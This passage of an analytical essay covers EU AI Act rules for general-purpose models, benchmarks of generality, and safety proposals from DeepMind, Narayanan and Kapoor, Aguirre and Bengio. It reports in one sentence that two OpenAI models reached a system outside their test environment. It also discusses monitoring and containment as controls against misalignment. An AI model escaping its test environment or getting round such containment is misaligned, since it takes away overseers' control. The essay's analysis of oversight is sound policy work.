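Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A company whose model crosses the $10^{25}$ threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is not among the most capable.

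The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

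These powers could help with the dispute over transfer. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, but the AI Office can ask the provider of any model on the EU market how it trained the model. But the office has few people to study the answers. Its unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

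### The category outside the law

The International AI Safety Reports, which advise governments but do not bind them, also cover only general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* starts from the more demanding idea of AGI and considers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

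DeepMind plans to prevent misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities and, if it finds any, restricting access to them and guarding the model's weights. To address misalignment, it combines better training with monitoring and access limits that should contain a model even if its training has failed. The plan assumes that general ability will not jump far ahead of what the added compute and research effort would suggest, so that developers can find problems in weaker systems first. The dispute about emergent abilities bears on this assumption. A smooth trend in average ability would support it, but a model could still cross the threshold for one dangerous task between two rounds of testing.

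### Can a finite test show generality?

The Act relies on generality, which some researchers think no benchmark can measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary, with one holding only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

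Raji and colleagues argued that supposedly general benchmarks resemble this museum. The team behind GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licences and data formats. The resulting tasks were all in English and all involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. In ImageNet, a collection of images for testing object recognition, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Adding more tasks or pictures would not solve the problem, just as adding rooms could not make the museum succeed.

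Raji and colleagues also objected to average scores. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for telling irises apart, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They recommended using benchmarks for specific, practical tasks, and studying broader behaviour through audits, analysis of errors and tests designed to make a system fail.

One reply is to define generality without a fixed list of tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define it as a model's expected score on a task drawn at random:

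$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

- $E_G(M)$ is the generality of model $M$.
- $t$ is a task.
- $Q$ is a probability distribution that determines how likely each task is to come up.
- $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model scores 0.9 at writing letters and 0.4 at calculating drug doses. In an office where 90% of the tasks are letters and 10% are doses, its generality is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.85. In a pharmacy with the opposite mix, it is 0.45. Testers can estimate this figure from a sample of tasks and draw new samples later, so they don't need a permanent list. But someone still has to choose $Q$, which can be as arbitrary as the museum's rooms.

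Dhar and colleagues point out that an average doesn't show whether a model fails easy tasks or hard ones. They add a second measure, which is higher when the tasks a model solves are close together in difficulty. Under their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5, while a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.1. The measure may describe how predictable a model is, but it would mislead a regulator looking for the most capable models.

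Researchers advising the EU have nevertheless proposed ways to measure what the legal terms describe. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* scores models in several areas of thinking, such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and combines the results into one measure of generality. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* would identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, weighted by principal component analysis. The objection by Raji and colleagues applies to both proposals, since any selection of tests leaves out most of what a model can do. But models' scores on different tests share a strong common factor, so a good selection can still roughly predict how a model will do on the tests left out.

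An assessor can show that a model is dangerous without proving that it is general or measuring its average performance over all tasks, because an attacker will choose the one task that is useful for an attack. One test can reveal such an ability, as the Firefox exploits did for Mythos Preview. The argument of Raji and colleagues is more troubling when applied to showing that a model is safe, because if no finite benchmark can show that a model is good at everything, none can show that it is bad at everything harmful.

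### Ability and control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think debates about AI risk pay too much attention to what systems can do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's ability from its power, which is how far it can change its surroundings. They argue that people decide how much power to give a system. People can limit that power with methods engineers already use for other technology, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs.

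They also doubt that developers can make a model safe by working on the model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information showing whether the user is advertising a product or trying to steal passwords, so much of the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters. This is true however general the model is, and it is a good reason not to rely on the model refusing harmful requests.

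The argument is weak where it assumes that people can set a system's power independently of its ability. The barriers around a model are largely software, and models have become very good at finding faults in software. The two OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face reached a system outside their test environment, so the limits on their access had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of containment, and that engineers can build better containment. But engineers need to know what the model can do to decide how strong the containment must be.

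Competition also affects how much authority people give models. A company that requires a person to approve every action will be slower than one that does not, and the delay is harder to justify the more reliable a model seems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and regulators to be cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. If they are right, models that can do many kinds of work will be given broad authority only slowly. But a model with stolen access could do serious damage without having authority over a whole industry.

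### Assessing each deployment

Sienicki and Sienicki extend the point about context, arguing that wider generalisation does not raise danger uniformly because the same new ability may help catch errors in one deployment and help someone do harm in another. They think assessments should often cover the whole deployed system, including the model, the software that runs it, its memory and tools, and the passwords it holds. A model that can only read a database cannot change the records directly, but it can still cause harm if a person, or another program with wider permissions, acts on its mistaken summary.

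The results with different harnesses support this view, since a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in one harness gave a very poor idea of what it could do in another. But they also show why testing cannot wait for the actual deployment. A provider may sell one model to thousands of companies that each connect it to different tools. If the provider publishes the weights, it may never learn what people have built. It has to decide whether to release a model before most deployments exist, and it cannot take back published weights.

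A practical compromise is to test the model twice. The provider first tests it with the best tools and harness it can find, to estimate the upper limit of what users could do with it. The company that deploys the model then tests the specific setup it will use. The AI Act divides responsibility roughly this way, because it requires providers to explain a model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it.

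The division is incomplete in late 2026. 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. The EU can already inspect a general-purpose model, but its detailed rules for a bank that uses the model to judge loan applications do not yet apply. Critics who want to regulate deployment can reasonably object that the rules for models took effect first.

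### Narrow models can be dangerous too

Some biological models do only one kind of work but could still contribute to a catastrophe. Evo, for example, is a family of models that predict DNA sequences much as language models predict text. In 2025 Samuel King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the original training data. But a model that could design working human viruses this way would be dangerous even without general abilities.

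The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA, so the formula above gives roughly $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is well over the first threshold, but the model does not generate language, images or video. The Commission's guidelines place a weather model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP outside the rules for this reason, and a DNA model would probably be outside them too. The broader definition that Bengio and colleagues use does cover AlphaFold 3.

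This is a convincing objection to any policy that treats narrow systems as safe. It is a weaker objection to the generality premise, which allows that narrow systems can also be dangerous. The developers of a DNA model know which field to worry about. They can consult experts on viruses, remove certain sequences from the training data and test for a fairly short list of dangerous abilities. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen what customers request. A general-purpose model adds to the problem because it can run the specialised model and explain the results to someone who lacks the training.

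### Aguirre's limit on combined abilities

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, rather than from generality alone. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he would let developers build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a highly capable but narrow protein model or a broad question-answering system with little autonomy, but not systems with all three. To prevent that combination, he proposes capping training at $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and limiting how fast a system may run. He would also make developers of systems that combine all three properties strictly liable for harm.

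The benefits people would give up have grown since he wrote. General-purpose models have proved famous conjectures and overtaken specialised systems at controlling robots, and they lead part of Anthropic's research. The robot results are the biggest problem for the proposal because they suggest that a narrow system can be worse even at its own job. Protein prediction, however, suggests that specialised models may lose little in fields such as structural biology, which have plenty of data and a clear measure of success. The losses would mainly affect work that crosses fields or takes many steps, such as running a research project.

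A cap on compute is easier to enforce than a ban on generality, because large training runs need a lot of specialised hardware. But it controls the three properties only indirectly. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute, which is why Recital 111 calls for adjusting the EU's thresholds over time. Countries that fear falling behind would also have to agree to a worldwide cap, and they would need to be able to inspect one another's data centres.

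### Keeping a model narrow

A developer could instead try to leave particular abilities out of a model, but experiments on this have had mixed results. When Shao and colleagues trained models without documents that mixed two languages, the models translated much worse but could still answer questions across languages. Removing data can therefore weaken an ability that depends on direct examples, while related abilities survive by transfer. If Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software came from learning ordinary programming, a developer could remove it only by making the model a worse programmer.

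Other people who have a model's weights and suitable data can also fine-tune it on a subject its developer left out, usually for far less than the original training cost. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but fine-tuning with much less compute could be enough to restore a dangerous skill.

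Restricting the product is easier. A bank can limit a general-purpose model to questions about accounts by filtering what customers ask and giving the model no other tools. The resulting product resembles Drexler's services, which can have broad knowledge but a narrow task. But the wider abilities remain in the weights, and a customer who gets past the filter or a thief who steals the weights can use them.

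### Bengio's system without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed building AI that is general but has no agency. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One develops theories to explain what it observes, and the other uses them to answer questions. The answers come with probabilities because several theories may fit the same evidence. The system would be designed to explain the world without pursuing any outcome in it. It could help scientists choose experiments, but it could not carry out a month's work for a company by itself, so it could not serve much of the market for agents.

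A Scientist AI could also become part of an agent, like the question-answering system that advised a mediocre trading program, because simple software could repeatedly ask it for the next action and carry out its answers. It therefore removes the danger of a system developing harmful goals of its own, but does little to stop a malicious user from supplying them.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm. A limit of 1% would block an agent from deleting a group of files if the estimate was 3%. This approach uses Millidge's point that judging an action is usually easier than devising one. But the guardrail has to judge actions in unfamiliar tasks, where the experiments by Slutzky and colleagues suggest that safe conduct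 is hard to learn. Working out what could go wrong in each new task requires the same kind of transfer that makes the agents hard to test.
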